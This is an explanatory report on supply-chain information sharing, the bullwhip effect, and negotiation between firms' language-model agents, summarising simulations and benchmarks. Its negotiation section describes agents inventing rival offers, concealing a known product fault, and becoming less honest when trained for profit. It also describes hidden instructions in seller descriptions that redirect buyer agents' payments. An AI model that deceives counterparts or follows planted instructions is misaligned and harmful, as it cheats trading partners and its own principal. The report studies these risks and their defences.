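Manufacturers with low forecasts exaggerated a lot, while those with high forecasts reported them almost exactly. Suppliers discounted every report, but discounted the exaggerated ones too little and the accurate ones too much. They still earned more by using the reports than by ignoring them. When the forecast was 400, building a capacity of 287 earned the supplier 4,305, compared with the 2,385 it would have earned by ignoring the report and building 159.

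Özer and colleagues attribute the results to trust and trustworthiness. In their model, lying causes discomfort that grows with the size of the lie, so a manufacturer exaggerates only up to a point, and the supplier treats the report as partly true. Habits from ordinary life, where people do meet again, could produce the same pattern.

### Whether agents would be as truthful

A firm can't count on the same restraint from a counterpart's agent. A language model learns from human writing and its developer may train it to be honest, so it might report a true forecast unless someone tells it not to. But a purchasing manager could tell it to add 30% to every forecast, and if it complied, it would inflate the forecasts it gave every supplier every week. Training an agent only to earn profit doesn't encourage honesty unless honesty is profitable. Researchers could test how language models behave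 by rerunning the forecast experiment with agents and varying how strongly the prompt stresses profit.

Agents may also make exaggeration less useful, because a supplier's program can compare every past forecast with the order that followed. If a buyer always adds 30%, the program can divide the forecast by 1.3. Irregular exaggeration does more damage, since the supplier can't correct for it.

### A simulation of true and false stock reports

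Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, simulated a factory and a retailer, each run by a program that learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. These programs were not language models. The factory reported its stock to the retailer, so information flowed in the opposite direction from the forecast example. The factory either said nothing, told the truth, lied, or chose among these each day. A lie was a random number between zero and the most the factory could store.

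Customers bought an average of 10 units a day in the high-demand version and 2 in the low-demand version. Each program was rewarded with either its own firm's profit or that profit minus a penalty whenever the other firm ran short. Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and removed the penalties from the results so the profits are comparable. Each cell gives the factory's result first and the retailer's second.

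| Demand | Reward | No report | True report | False report | Factory chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Own profit | 1,696 and −373 | 1,693 and −376 | 1,711 and −376 | 1,672 and −361 |
| High | Own profit minus penalty | 1,653 and −391 | 1,636 and −440 | 1,719 and −407 | 1,651 and −363 |
| Low | Own profit | 43 and −95 | 72 and −191 | −6 and −139 | 46 and −174 |
| Low | Own profit minus penalty | 5 and 3 | 110 and −88 | −10 and −135 | 34 and −89 |

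When demand was high, lying earned the factory the most and also gave the highest total for the two firms. Under the own-profit reward, it raised the total from 1,323 to 1,335, with the factory gaining 15 and the retailer losing 3. A difference of less than 1% over ten runs may be chance, and Wang and colleagues note that both firms had to keep so much stock that information could make little difference. The lies were random numbers, which a retailer can learn to ignore, so they were closer to noise than to deception. A factory that claimed to have full stock whenever it was about to run out could do more harm.

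When demand was low, the factory did best by telling the truth and worst by lying. The retailer, however, did worse with true reports than with none under either reward. Under the own-profit reward, it kept an average of 5.5 units in stock when it could see the factory's stock, compared with 9 when it couldn't, and ran out about three times as often. Wang and colleagues conclude that truth helped both firms, but they compare true reports under the penalty with no reports under the own-profit reward.

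The firms could fix this with a payment. Under the penalty, true reports earned the factory 105 more than having no reports, and cost the retailer 91. If the factory paid the retailer 98, each would be about 7 better off. Without the payment, the retailer would do better to refuse the information, or at least stop relying on it.

The retailer in the simulation buys at 6 and sells at 6, so it loses money in almost every case. A real retailer would renegotiate or leave, which limits how well the results apply to real firms. The results also give little reason to expect that agents will learn on their own that honesty is more profitable. When the factory could choose each day whether to tell the truth, with low demand and a reward based on its own profit, it lied about 40% of the time, although always telling the truth would have earned it more.

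### How orders swing more widely up the chain

In a chain of three or more firms, most firms see customer demand only through the orders they receive. Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a factory each keep one week's sales in stock and treat the latest week's sales as their forecast. Each week, a firm replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock to the new forecast:

Order = this week's sales + (this week's sales − last week's sales)

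To keep the example short, orders and goods arrive within the week. Customers have been buying 10 units a week and start buying 12 in week 2.

| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

When customers bought two more units a week, the factory's output rose from 10 to 26 and then fell to 2, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Every firm followed a sensible-looking rule, but the wholesaler mistook the shop's one-time restocking for lasting demand, and the factory made the same mistake with the wholesaler's order.

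If all three firms could see what customers bought, they would each raise their stock from 10 to 12 and no further. In week 2 the wholesaler would order 16, the factory would make 18, and from week 3 everyone would be at 12. Suppose the factory pays 3 extra in overtime for each unit above 20 in a week. Seeing the shop's sales figures would then save the factory 18. The shop gets none of this saving unless somebody pays for the figures, and it may prefer to keep them secret if the factory's owner also sells to the public.

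Forecasting from orders is one of four causes that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang identified in 1997. The others are ordering in large batches, price changes, and rationing, which leads buyers to inflate their orders to get a larger share of scarce goods. Rationing gives buyers the same reason to exaggerate as the supplier's limited capacity did in the first example.

People make the swings worse. Much of the evidence comes from the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another and wait weeks for delivery. Sterman found in 1989 that players pay too little attention to goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order more than they need. Croson and Donohue later found that the swings remained even after they removed all four of the causes above.

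### An early test of agents that talk to each other

In 2024, Jannelli and colleagues tested whether language models could reduce these swings by communicating. They ran 24 experiments on a chain of three firms. Four experiments used simple ordering rules, and 20 used agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The goal was low costs in half of the experiments and small swings in the other half. Customers wanted up to 20 units per period, and no firm could order more than 100.

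In the simplest arrangement, each agent saw only its own stock, unfilled orders and past orders. In others, agents exchanged information with their neighbors, received a forecast from a small program, or did both. For the cost experiments, the program fitted a straight line to the last 30 periods of demand. When agents negotiated, each pair of neighbors treated their two forecasts as the ends of a range and spent three rounds discussing an order within that range.

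| Who set the orders | Total cost with Flash | Total cost with Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 221,532 | 172,624 |
| Agents sharing information | 80,822 | 116,508 |
| Agents alone, with a forecast | 15,967 | 16,645 |
| Agents sharing information, with a forecast | 25,947 | 13,431 |
| Agents negotiating, with a forecast | 12,790 | 15,393 |

A rule that refilled stock to 100 whenever it fell below 60 cost 159,094, less than either model's agents cost on their own. A rule that ordered whatever the forecasting program predicted cost 16,645. Pro's agents cost exactly the same with a forecast, so they probably just ordered the predicted amount.

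Sharing information reduced the cost by 64% with Flash and 33% with Pro, but the forecast alone reduced it by more than 90% with either. Negotiation beat the forecasting rule by 23% with Flash and 8% with Pro. Most of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary statistical method rather than conversation. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may not appear in repeated runs.

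Conversation did more to reduce the swings. Negotiation gave the best result with both models. With Flash, it was about a third better than sharing information and forecasts, and with Pro it was about two thirds better. The agents usually settled on the average of their two numbers. Otherwise, the firm nearer the customer tended to insist and its supplier tended to give way, which helped because that firm had better information about demand.

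A rival could easily exploit the same habit. If a supplier's agent usually gives way or meets the buyer halfway, a buyer that wants spare capacity can get it by naming a higher number. Jannelli and colleagues' agents had no reason to do this because they were all trying to improve results for the whole chain. The researchers left uncooperative agents to future work.

### Newer models with a shared goal

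In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had newer models play the beer game with the shared goal of minimizing total cost. Each model ran all four firms, with a separate agent for each, and played the same 25-week game 30 times. The researchers compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a very small model that reasons before it answers, had costs 77% lower than the students'.

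| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on simulated chains | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The same model facing the same customers could do well in one game and badly in the next. The retailer's orders varied little between games, but the variation increased further up the chain and over time. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. A factory at the top of the chain has to cope with swings in orders that come only from the buying firms' software.

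Asking each agent for 10 or 100 answers and using the most common one did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound rule for ordering, so they kept making the same errors, such as ignoring goods already on the way. Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand worked better, reducing Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. A firm can cap its own agent's spending without anyone else's cooperation, but it has to estimate demand first, and a tight cap would stop the agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

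In experiments on sharing information, a central program that could see the whole chain told every agent what customers had bought that week, and costs fell by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. When the program added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini improved greatly, but the stronger models did worse than with the current figure alone. Data on stock and on goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. Firms that want to reveal little may therefore get much of the benefit by sharing only the week's customer purchases. That figure is still sensitive if the supplier competes with the retailer, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. The other firms also need some assurance that the figure is true, which cryptographic proofs may be able to provide.

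True information can do harm if agents overreact to it. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated an importer whose port might close for three days. About a week before the storm, a warning gave a 50% chance of closure, and a second warning later raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. These probabilities were correct. The importer would miss about 12 units if the port closed, so its expected loss at the first warning was 6 units.

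Agents running on four language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain that added stock equal to the expected loss. Most of them also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port did not supply directly. On average, the warning raised costs for all four models, significantly for two of them, although it lowered costs for the best simple ordering rule. Even when the port did close, the warning did not leave the agents measurably better off. Joo and colleagues also cite a simulation of a drug supply chain by Cui and colleagues, in which early shortage alerts more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers.

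A firm that shares a forecast with a counterpart's agent should therefore consider how the agent will use it. Saying "demand may double" could cause more trouble than saying "we expect to order six extra units", even if both are true. The supplier can protect itself by having an ordinary program turn the forecast into an order and requiring its agent to explain any departure from that order.

### Agents that work for their own firm

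A shared goal removes the main difficulty in negotiations between rivals. A retailer that smooths its orders may have to hold more stock so that the factory can save on overtime. It doesn't matter which firm pays if both agents are minimizing total cost, but if each agent works for its own firm, the retailer's agent has no reason to accept the extra expense.

Long and colleagues examined this by training agents in two ways. The joint training in the table above reduced the average cost by 40%. When they instead trained a separate copy of Qwen-3 4B for each firm, using only that firm's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that agents which each pursue a local objective do not learn to coordinate.

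Selfish goals may not be the whole explanation. In the joint training that Long and colleagues report, each agent's reward also came from its own firm's costs, but all four agents updated a single model. That model therefore learned from the positions of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, while each separate copy learned from one position as the other three copies kept changing. If shared experience is what matters, a software company could train a model on simulated chains, and rivals could all benefit from it without giving anyone their records. The simulated chains would have to resemble the real one, and each firm could still instruct the finished agent to put its own profit first.

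*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) gave each of four agents its own company and scored it on that company's cash and stock. The agents could post short public messages. Three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, each played six 12-period games, three of which included a fire at the supplier's plant. Amar measured the bullwhip effect by dividing the variance of a firm's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio of 1 means no amplification.

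| Who set the orders | Ratio at the retailer | Ratio at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: pass on each order unchanged, no fire | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rule: restore stock to a target, no fire | 5.8 | 41 |
| Language models, with and without the fire | 7 to 25 | 13 to 179 |

Two of the models skipped ordering in 39% to 60% of decisions and then ordered in large lots, although the game had no delivery charge to justify this. In one typical run, the retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0, while customers bought about 12 units every period. Retailers still filled at least 94% of customer orders, but the firms together usually scored lower than they did under the simple rules.

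These swings occurred even though the agents volunteered messages about their orders, stock or forecasts with 170 to 207 of each model's 288 decisions. Agents that share information freely may still lack the skill to use it. However, Amar did not report how accurate the messages were, and every game had the message board, so the swings might have been worse without it.

When Amar reran GPT-6 Luna's games with the same customers and the same fire, the supplier's ratio in one game went from 8 to 134. The fire seemed to multiply the factory's swings by six in one set of results and made almost no difference in the other. This is Amar's most useful result for a firm planning its own test, because a firm that tried an agent in three simulated seasons could easily buy the wrong one.

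Other tests are narrower. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) has a single agent play the beer game while fixed formulas run the other firms. This suits a company that is the first in its chain to use an agent, but it can't show how several agents amplify one another's mistakes. In the Supply Chain Management League, an annual contest, programs run competing factories, negotiate contracts with each other, and are ranked by their own profit. A high rank shows that a program bargains and plans well against the other entrants. To learn whether its trading partners gained too, the organizers would have to compare the partners' profits with what those partners could have earned without it.

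## Deception, manipulation and leaks during a negotiation

A conventional ordering system reads a counterpart's message only as entries in fixed fields, such as a quantity of 40 and a payment of 1,800, and rejects a sales pitch typed into the quantity field. A language model receives its principal's mandate and the counterpart's messages as one stream of text, and anything in that stream can affect its next reply. A counterpart can therefore influence the agent without improving the offer. The model also writes free text, so it can reveal information that an ordering system has no field for.

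Four kinds of failure follow from this:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| False claims | The retailer's agent invents a rival offer, or the supplier's agent reports an inspection that never took place |
| Persuasion into poor terms | The supplier's agent warns that prices rise tonight, and the retailer's agent accepts 1,950 without a counteroffer |
| Hidden instructions | A supplier's brochure contains text that tries to direct any AI agent reading it |
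| Disclosure | The retailer's agent reveals that it could pay 2,000, or the supplier's agent mentions another customer's price |

A profit check stops few of these. For example, if the retailer pays 1,950 for the 40 units, it still earns 450, which is above its walk-away value of 400.

### False claims and hard bargaining

An agent that opens at 1,500, keeps its limit secret and rejects three offers in a row is bargaining hard without saying anything false. An agent that invents an offer from another manufacturer is lying. Saying "I can't go above 1,700" when the true limit is 2,000 falls between the two, because the statement is false but experienced negotiators expect such claims and discount them.

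In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained against copies of themselves over groceries such as a bag of rice. In each round, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew its own and only a range for its counterpart's. GPT-5.2 then scored the better-informed agent's honesty, giving 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true claims, 2 for withholding information without lying, and 4 for helping the other side against its own interest. Each row of the table covers 80 negotiations with a better-informed seller and 80 with a better-informed buyer.

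| Model | Honesty of informed seller | Its share of the surplus | Honesty of informed buyer | Its share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

Every model misled its counterpart. Even so, the informed side always got less than half the surplus, although bargaining theory predicts it should get most of it. The less-informed agents opened with ambitious offers, about two thirds of which went beyond their counterpart's true limit. They conceded a lot afterwards but still finished ahead. The informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more than when both sides knew everything.

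The experiment had no truthful agents for comparison, so it can't show whether honesty would have earned more. AI judges also disagree about what counts as lying. In a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 judged sellers to be lying outright in 3% of its ratings, compared with 13% for GLM 5.2 and 25% for Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest bargaining agents in this section's experiments, and developers have released stronger models since.

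Lies about the goods may be more profitable than lies about limits. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), every model tested as a seller concealed a transmission fault it knew about in the goods. An automatic monitor flagged 83 to 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. Sellers got higher prices without a monitor, as expected, since a buyer that learns of a fault should pay less.

### Whether a firm should want its agent to bluff

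Suppose the retailer expects to settle at 1,800, for a gain of 200. If its agent invents a rival offer and the supplier believes it, the payment falls to 1,700 and the gain rises to 300. If the supplier doesn't believe it and walks away, the retailer gains nothing. In a single negotiation, the bluff therefore raises the retailer's average gain as long as it fails less than a third of the time. But if being caught also cost the retailer its next ten orders, each worth 200, even a 5% chance of discovery would make bluffing worse on average than negotiating honestly.

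Training an agent only for profit can make it more deceptive, even if no one asks it to deceive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. When the trained model sold to an untrained buyer that didn't know its limit, it became less honest and raised prices by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. With the stronger method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer typically lost money. When the trained model played both sides, it closed fewer deals, and in one condition the two sides' total gain fell from 90% to 83% of the available surplus. A firm may profit from a deceptive agent while others remain honest, but if all firms train their agents this way, they may have less to share.

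A sensible mandate would let the agent make ambitious offers and keep the firm's limits private, but forbid it to invent facts. The firm gives up little, since the misleading claims in the grocery negotiations brought no visible advantage. A written instruction to bluff would also be awkward evidence in a dispute. An ordinary program can enforce part of the rule by checking claims about stock, shipments or completed work against the firm's records before the agent sends them. Claims about rival offers are harder to check unless the firm records those offers too.

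### Persuasion and hidden instructions

An agent can accept a poor deal even if the other side says nothing false. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers against a Gemini 3 Flash seller. The seller's opening price was above the buyer's limit, and negotiations lasted up to ten rounds. Nearly all ended in a deal, but the buyers gave away almost all the surplus. The three newer models bargained diligently in about 90% of cases and still got poor prices. Telling GPT-5.4 to check every source and fight for its user raised its share of the surplus by only 12 percentage points.

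Sonnet 4.6 got about half the surplus as a buyer in the grocery negotiations when both sides knew each other's limits. The difference may be because both sides named prices at the same time in those negotiations, whereas a buyer that starts from a price it can't afford may treat any price within its limit as a success. A firm can reduce this effect by having its agent make the first offer or giving it a target price well below its limit.

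Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested manipulation more directly in a simulated market where customers' agents bought meals or hired contractors. Some businesses added fake certifications, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. The agents differed widely in how they responded:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to every tactic.
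- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful hidden instructions.
- GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several tactics, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business.

All the models, including the resistant ones, tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A supplier could exploit this without lies or hidden text by replying a second sooner. The buyer can prevent this by having an ordinary program collect proposals until a deadline and show them to the agent together in random order.

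These models date from 2025, and the resistant ones faced only attacks the researchers had prepared. Downloadable models remain a concern. In Liu's tests, when the counterpart's message contained a hidden instruction, agents running on these models followed it 5% to 57% of the time.

### What agents give away

Liu also measured what an agent loses by revealing its limit. A hand-written program captured 70% of the surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the program captured none, because the programmed counterpart offered exactly the limit and did not change its offer. The language models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

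The loss might be much smaller against another language model. The informed agents in the grocery negotiations knew their counterparts' limits from the start and still got less than half the surplus. But a firm can't count on this, because an ordinary program or a human buyer could exploit the information as fully as Liu's counterpart did.

Longer conversations give an agent more chances to leak private information. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 combinations of two agents and a task, such as negotiating with a landlord. The sender held some personal facts that the task required it to share and others that it should have kept private. Leaks increased by up to three times when conversations grew from one turn to six. The table shows averages for four of the seven models at six turns.

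| Model | Necessary facts shared | Private facts leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 27.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 33.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 40.5% | 4.0% |

At a rate of 4%, an agent holding 100 private facts would leak four of them per conversation. None of the seven models shared much of the information the task needed while leaking little. They were older, downloadable models handling invented personal profiles, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how leading models would behave in purchasing. The basic difficulty still applies there, because a supplier's agent that answers every question about a delay is more likely to mention the customer whose order caused it.

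*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) studied larger negotiations, in which three to seven agents had to agree unanimously within ten rounds and their private information affected which solutions would work. When nobody told the agents which facts were secret, GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0%. An explicit list of secrets, with penalties for disclosure, reduced these rates only to 25.0% and 50.7%. Most of the leaks were hints; GPT-5 fully disclosed 5% of the secrets and Gemini about 10%. But a hint can be enough to give a secret away. For example, if a buyer's agent says that a quick answer "would really help", the supplier can guess that the factory is running out of parts.

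Leaks can also occur before a message reaches the counterpart. A supplier might use separate agents for prices and stock that share a memory. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that sensitive data often passes through internal messages and shared memories, where a check of the final output misses it. If the pricing agent for one customer can read notes about another customer, the supplier depends on that agent never repeating them.

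### Who can control what when agents cross company boundaries

A firm can inspect its own agent but not its counterpart's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore classifies deployments by the rules that all the interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. Its three tiers are:

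- **Singular governance.** One organization governs every agent, as when a retailer's stock agent passes requests to its own purchasing agent. The retailer can change or stop either one.
- **Federated governance.** Several organizations govern their own agents but accept common rules, for example on a marketplace that both the retailer and the supplier have joined. A firm can't change another member's agent, but the marketplace can set conditions.
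- **Open environments.** Agents meet with no common authority, as when an unknown buyer's agent contacts the supplier over the internet. Each side has to verify what it can and distrust the rest.

A company can move to a riskier tier without noticing. Suppose the retailer builds an agent to negotiate with the supplier's sales staff, and one of them starts using an agent to write replies. The retailer's system hasn't changed, but it now exchanges messages with a program that the retailer doesn't govern and hasn't tested.

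The Gradient Institute attributes deceptive bargaining by agents to the gap between what a principal intends and how its agent interprets the instructions. A firm may have promised to deal fairly, while its agent finds that a false claim brings a better price. The agent might misstate its position, keep its word on small deals and then break it on a large one, or exploit a flaw in the other agent, such as a habit of splitting the difference. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, so it shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is in trade.

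Honest mistakes can spread from firm to firm too. A supplier's agent might invent a delivery date, which a wholesaler's agent then promises to five shops. Each firm now has a record that seems to confirm the date, and none can see the whole path the date took. Something similar happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers shared files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

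Hidden instructions can spread in the same way if they tell each agent to pass them on. One count found 506 attempts to plant instructions on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, within 72 hours. The count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, and a supplier portal with known members should attract fewer attempts.

The Gradient Institute assigns controls to the firm, the agreement between firms, or their shared infrastructure. The table lists the institute's main suggestions for three problems.

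| Problem | Each firm | Agreement between firms | Common infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive bargaining | Human approval for large or irreversible commitments | Rules of conduct, dispute resolution and cancellation periods | Records of past conduct, verifiable claims and binding commitments |
| Spreading instructions | Filters, rephrasing and minimal permissions | Joint tests that include a deliberately compromised agent | Monitored channels and labels that trace text to its origin |
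| Misunderstood terms | Structured messages and requests for clarification | Shared definitions of terms such as "delivery" | Enforced message formats and a shared test environment |

To help prevent leaks, a firm can give its agent a separate working memory for each counterpart and inspect outgoing messages. Prevention is especially important because the firm can't recall data once another company has it. A counterpart may also ask the agent to continue negotiating on another website or messaging service, where the marketplace can't monitor the exchange. The firm should therefore let its agent connect only to approved services.

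The framework is more useful for assigning responsibility than for choosing between controls, because it doesn't measure how much each control helps or how many good deals that control prevents. A small supplier that meets a large buyer outside any marketplace can rely only on the controls in the firm's own column.

### What the defenses cost in lost agreements

The strictest defense is to let agents exchange only structured offers, with no free text. This blocks verbal persuasion and most hidden instructions, and an agent can then reveal its limit only through its offers. In a simple price negotiation, agents may lose little by giving up free text. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages between GPT-5.2 agents, prices changed significantly in only one of four conditions, where the better-informed seller did better without them.

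When the messages were removed, the agreement rate of the seller trained for profit with the stronger method fell from 76% to 30% if the buyer didn't know its limit, and from 63% to 2.5% if the buyer did. Every negotiation had a price that would have benefited both sides, so the failures wasted surplus. But with messages, the average price had been slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer should have refused many of the lost agreements.

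Structured offers have greater drawbacks when the firms have several issues to settle. If the form has one field for quantity and one for delivery date, the supplier can't propose sending 15 units now and 25 in a month. Firms can add fields for common trades, but not for ones nobody has thought of yet. They also have to agree on what the fields mean, since one firm might read "deadline" as the day goods leave the factory and the other as the day they arrive.

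Filtering keeps the conversation open but sometimes blocks harmless messages. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of messages and a negotiation takes eight, the chance that it interrupts the negotiation is:

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

If half of those interruptions ended the talks, the firm would lose almost 4% of its agreements. It can avoid most of this loss by asking the sender to rephrase instead of breaking off the talks. Filters also miss some leaks. A filter that searches for "2,000" will catch a plain statement of the retailer's limit but not "twice what we paid last spring".

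A firm can also have a separate model, with no access to secrets and no power to act, rewrite each incoming message before the negotiating agent sees it. Rewriting can disrupt hidden instructions, but it might also drop a condition such as "if you pay within ten days". The firm should therefore pass the offer itself to the agent in fixed fields and use the rewritten text only for explanations.

Telling an agent to keep secrets is easy, but it does little to prevent leaks and may reduce agreement. When Juneja and colleagues gave GPT-4 explicit secrecy instructions, its leak rate fell from 61.4% to 56.0% and its rate of unanimous agreement fell from 13.5% to 9.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement fell from 7.9% to 6.6%. The benchmark has 200 tasks, so the drops amount to at most about nine agreements for GPT-4 and three for Gemini, and may be due to chance. The low agreement rates also reflect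 the difficulty of getting several parties to accept one plan.

Keeping the secret from the agent is safer. The retailer could tell its agent that the limit is 1,850 and keep the true limit of 2,000 in a separate program. If the supplier's lowest acceptable payment is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1,600 to 2,000, the agent would miss 37.5% of the possible deals but only 14% of the total surplus, because the missed deals are the least valuable.

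The retailer can recover many of those deals by letting the agent ask the program, or a manager, whether a higher offer is acceptable. But this can leak the retailer's limit if a supplier can propose tentative prices and learn whether each is acceptable. Four well-chosen questions would narrow a range 400 wide to one 25 wide. The agent should therefore ask only about offers the supplier has committed to honor, and the retailer should cap the number of questions per negotiation.

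Withholding other customers' data prevents fewer agreements, because an agent rarely needs another customer's price to make a deal. A supplier can run a separate agent for each customer and use an ordinary program to send each agent the number of units it may promise. But if the available quantity drops from 500 to 200 overnight, a customer can infer that somebody else ordered 300. The supplier could hide this by releasing capacity to each agent in fixed weekly amounts, but it would then turn away some orders it could have filled.

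## Learning whom to trust from past dealings

Filters and secrecy limit the harm a dishonest counterpart can do in a single negotiation. Firms that trade repeatedly have further protection because a firm that cheats can lose later orders. Repeated trade also gives firms records that help them predict a counterpart's behavior.

### How repeated trade makes honesty pay

Suppose the retailer buys 40 units for 1,800 every month. The supplier earns 1,000 a month, compared with 800 under separate pricing. One month it could secretly use a cheaper material, save 300 and earn 1,300. If the retailer discovers this after paying, it returns to separate pricing for good, and the supplier then earns 800 a month.

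Cheating therefore gains the supplier 300 once and costs it 200 in each later month. Let δ be the value of next month's money to the supplier as a fraction of this month's. Honesty pays if:

200 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 300

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ), so the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. Honesty is worthwhile if next month counts at least 0.6 times as much as this month.

Interest alone would put δ at about 0.99, but δ also includes the chance that there will be another order. If the retailer has an even chance of dropping the product each month, δ is below 0.5 and the supplier does better by cheating. A known end date is worse, because the supplier has nothing to lose in the last month and will cheat then whatever happened before. It then has no reason to be honest in the month before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first order. Firms can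 avoid this by leaving the end date open.

Slow detection also weakens the incentive to be honest. If the retailer takes k months to notice the cheaper material, the supplier gains 300 each month until then, and honesty pays only if δᵏ ≥ 0.6. For a fault that takes a year to appear, δ must be at least 0.96.

Hard bargaining has a similar effect. If the retailer's stronger agent has pushed the payment down to 1,650, the supplier earns only 50 a month more than under separate pricing. It then has little to lose, so δ must be at least 0.86 for honesty to be worthwhile.

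An agent that tries to earn as much as possible on the current order will ignore this unless its mandate includes the value of later orders. At δ = 0.9, for example, continued cooperation is worth 1,800 to the supplier, so the supplier could tell its agent to treat a broken promise as costing that much.

Ending cooperation after one bad delivery, which economists call a trigger strategy, is risky when honest firms make mistakes. If 5% of an honest supplier's deliveries are faulty, the retailer has a 46% chance of ending a good relationship within a year. It could instead review each year as a whole and leave only if at least three deliveries were faulty, which reduces that chance to 2%. But the supplier could then cheat once or twice a year and blame accidents.

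*Information Sharing in a Long-term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues) applies this reasoning to demand forecasts. In its model, a customer misstates its forecast in a single deal, but truthful forecasts can be an equilibrium of a long relationship if the supplier periodically reviews them. Such reviews tolerate more errors than a trigger strategy but require more monitoring. In an earlier thesis, *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, Ren (2003) found that honesty is more likely to last when the industry is stable, the firms value long relationships, and exaggerated forecasts are fairly easy to detect. These results matched evidence from makers of semiconductor equipment.

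### Turning a record into a trust score

A firm with thousands of counterparts needs a quick way to summarize each one's record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that many later systems use:

Trust score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of past dealings that went well and badly. A supplier with 8 good dealings and 1 bad one scores 9/11, or about 0.82. A supplier with no record scores 0.5, and one good dealing raises this only to 0.67. The formula gives the probability that the next dealing will go well, assuming every level of reliability was equally likely before the first one.

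A dealing can count as partly good and partly bad. If a tenth of a shipment arrives damaged, the retailer can count 0.9 of a good dealing and 0.1 of a bad one. It can also give more weight to larger orders. Suppose the supplier delivered eight orders worth 100 each and failed on one worth 1,800. If each 100 counts as one dealing, the score is 9/28, or 0.32, instead of the 0.82 it would be if every order counted equally.

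The basic formula treats a counterpart's reliability as fixed, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. If a supplier began to cheat every time after 100 good dealings, it would take 100 bad dealings to bring its score down to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of all earlier evidence each time new evidence arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the same supplier would fall below 0.5 after seven bad dealings. The forgetting factor also makes the order of dealings matter. The supplier with 8 good dealings and 1 bad one scores 0.75 if the bad one came last and 0.82 if it came first.

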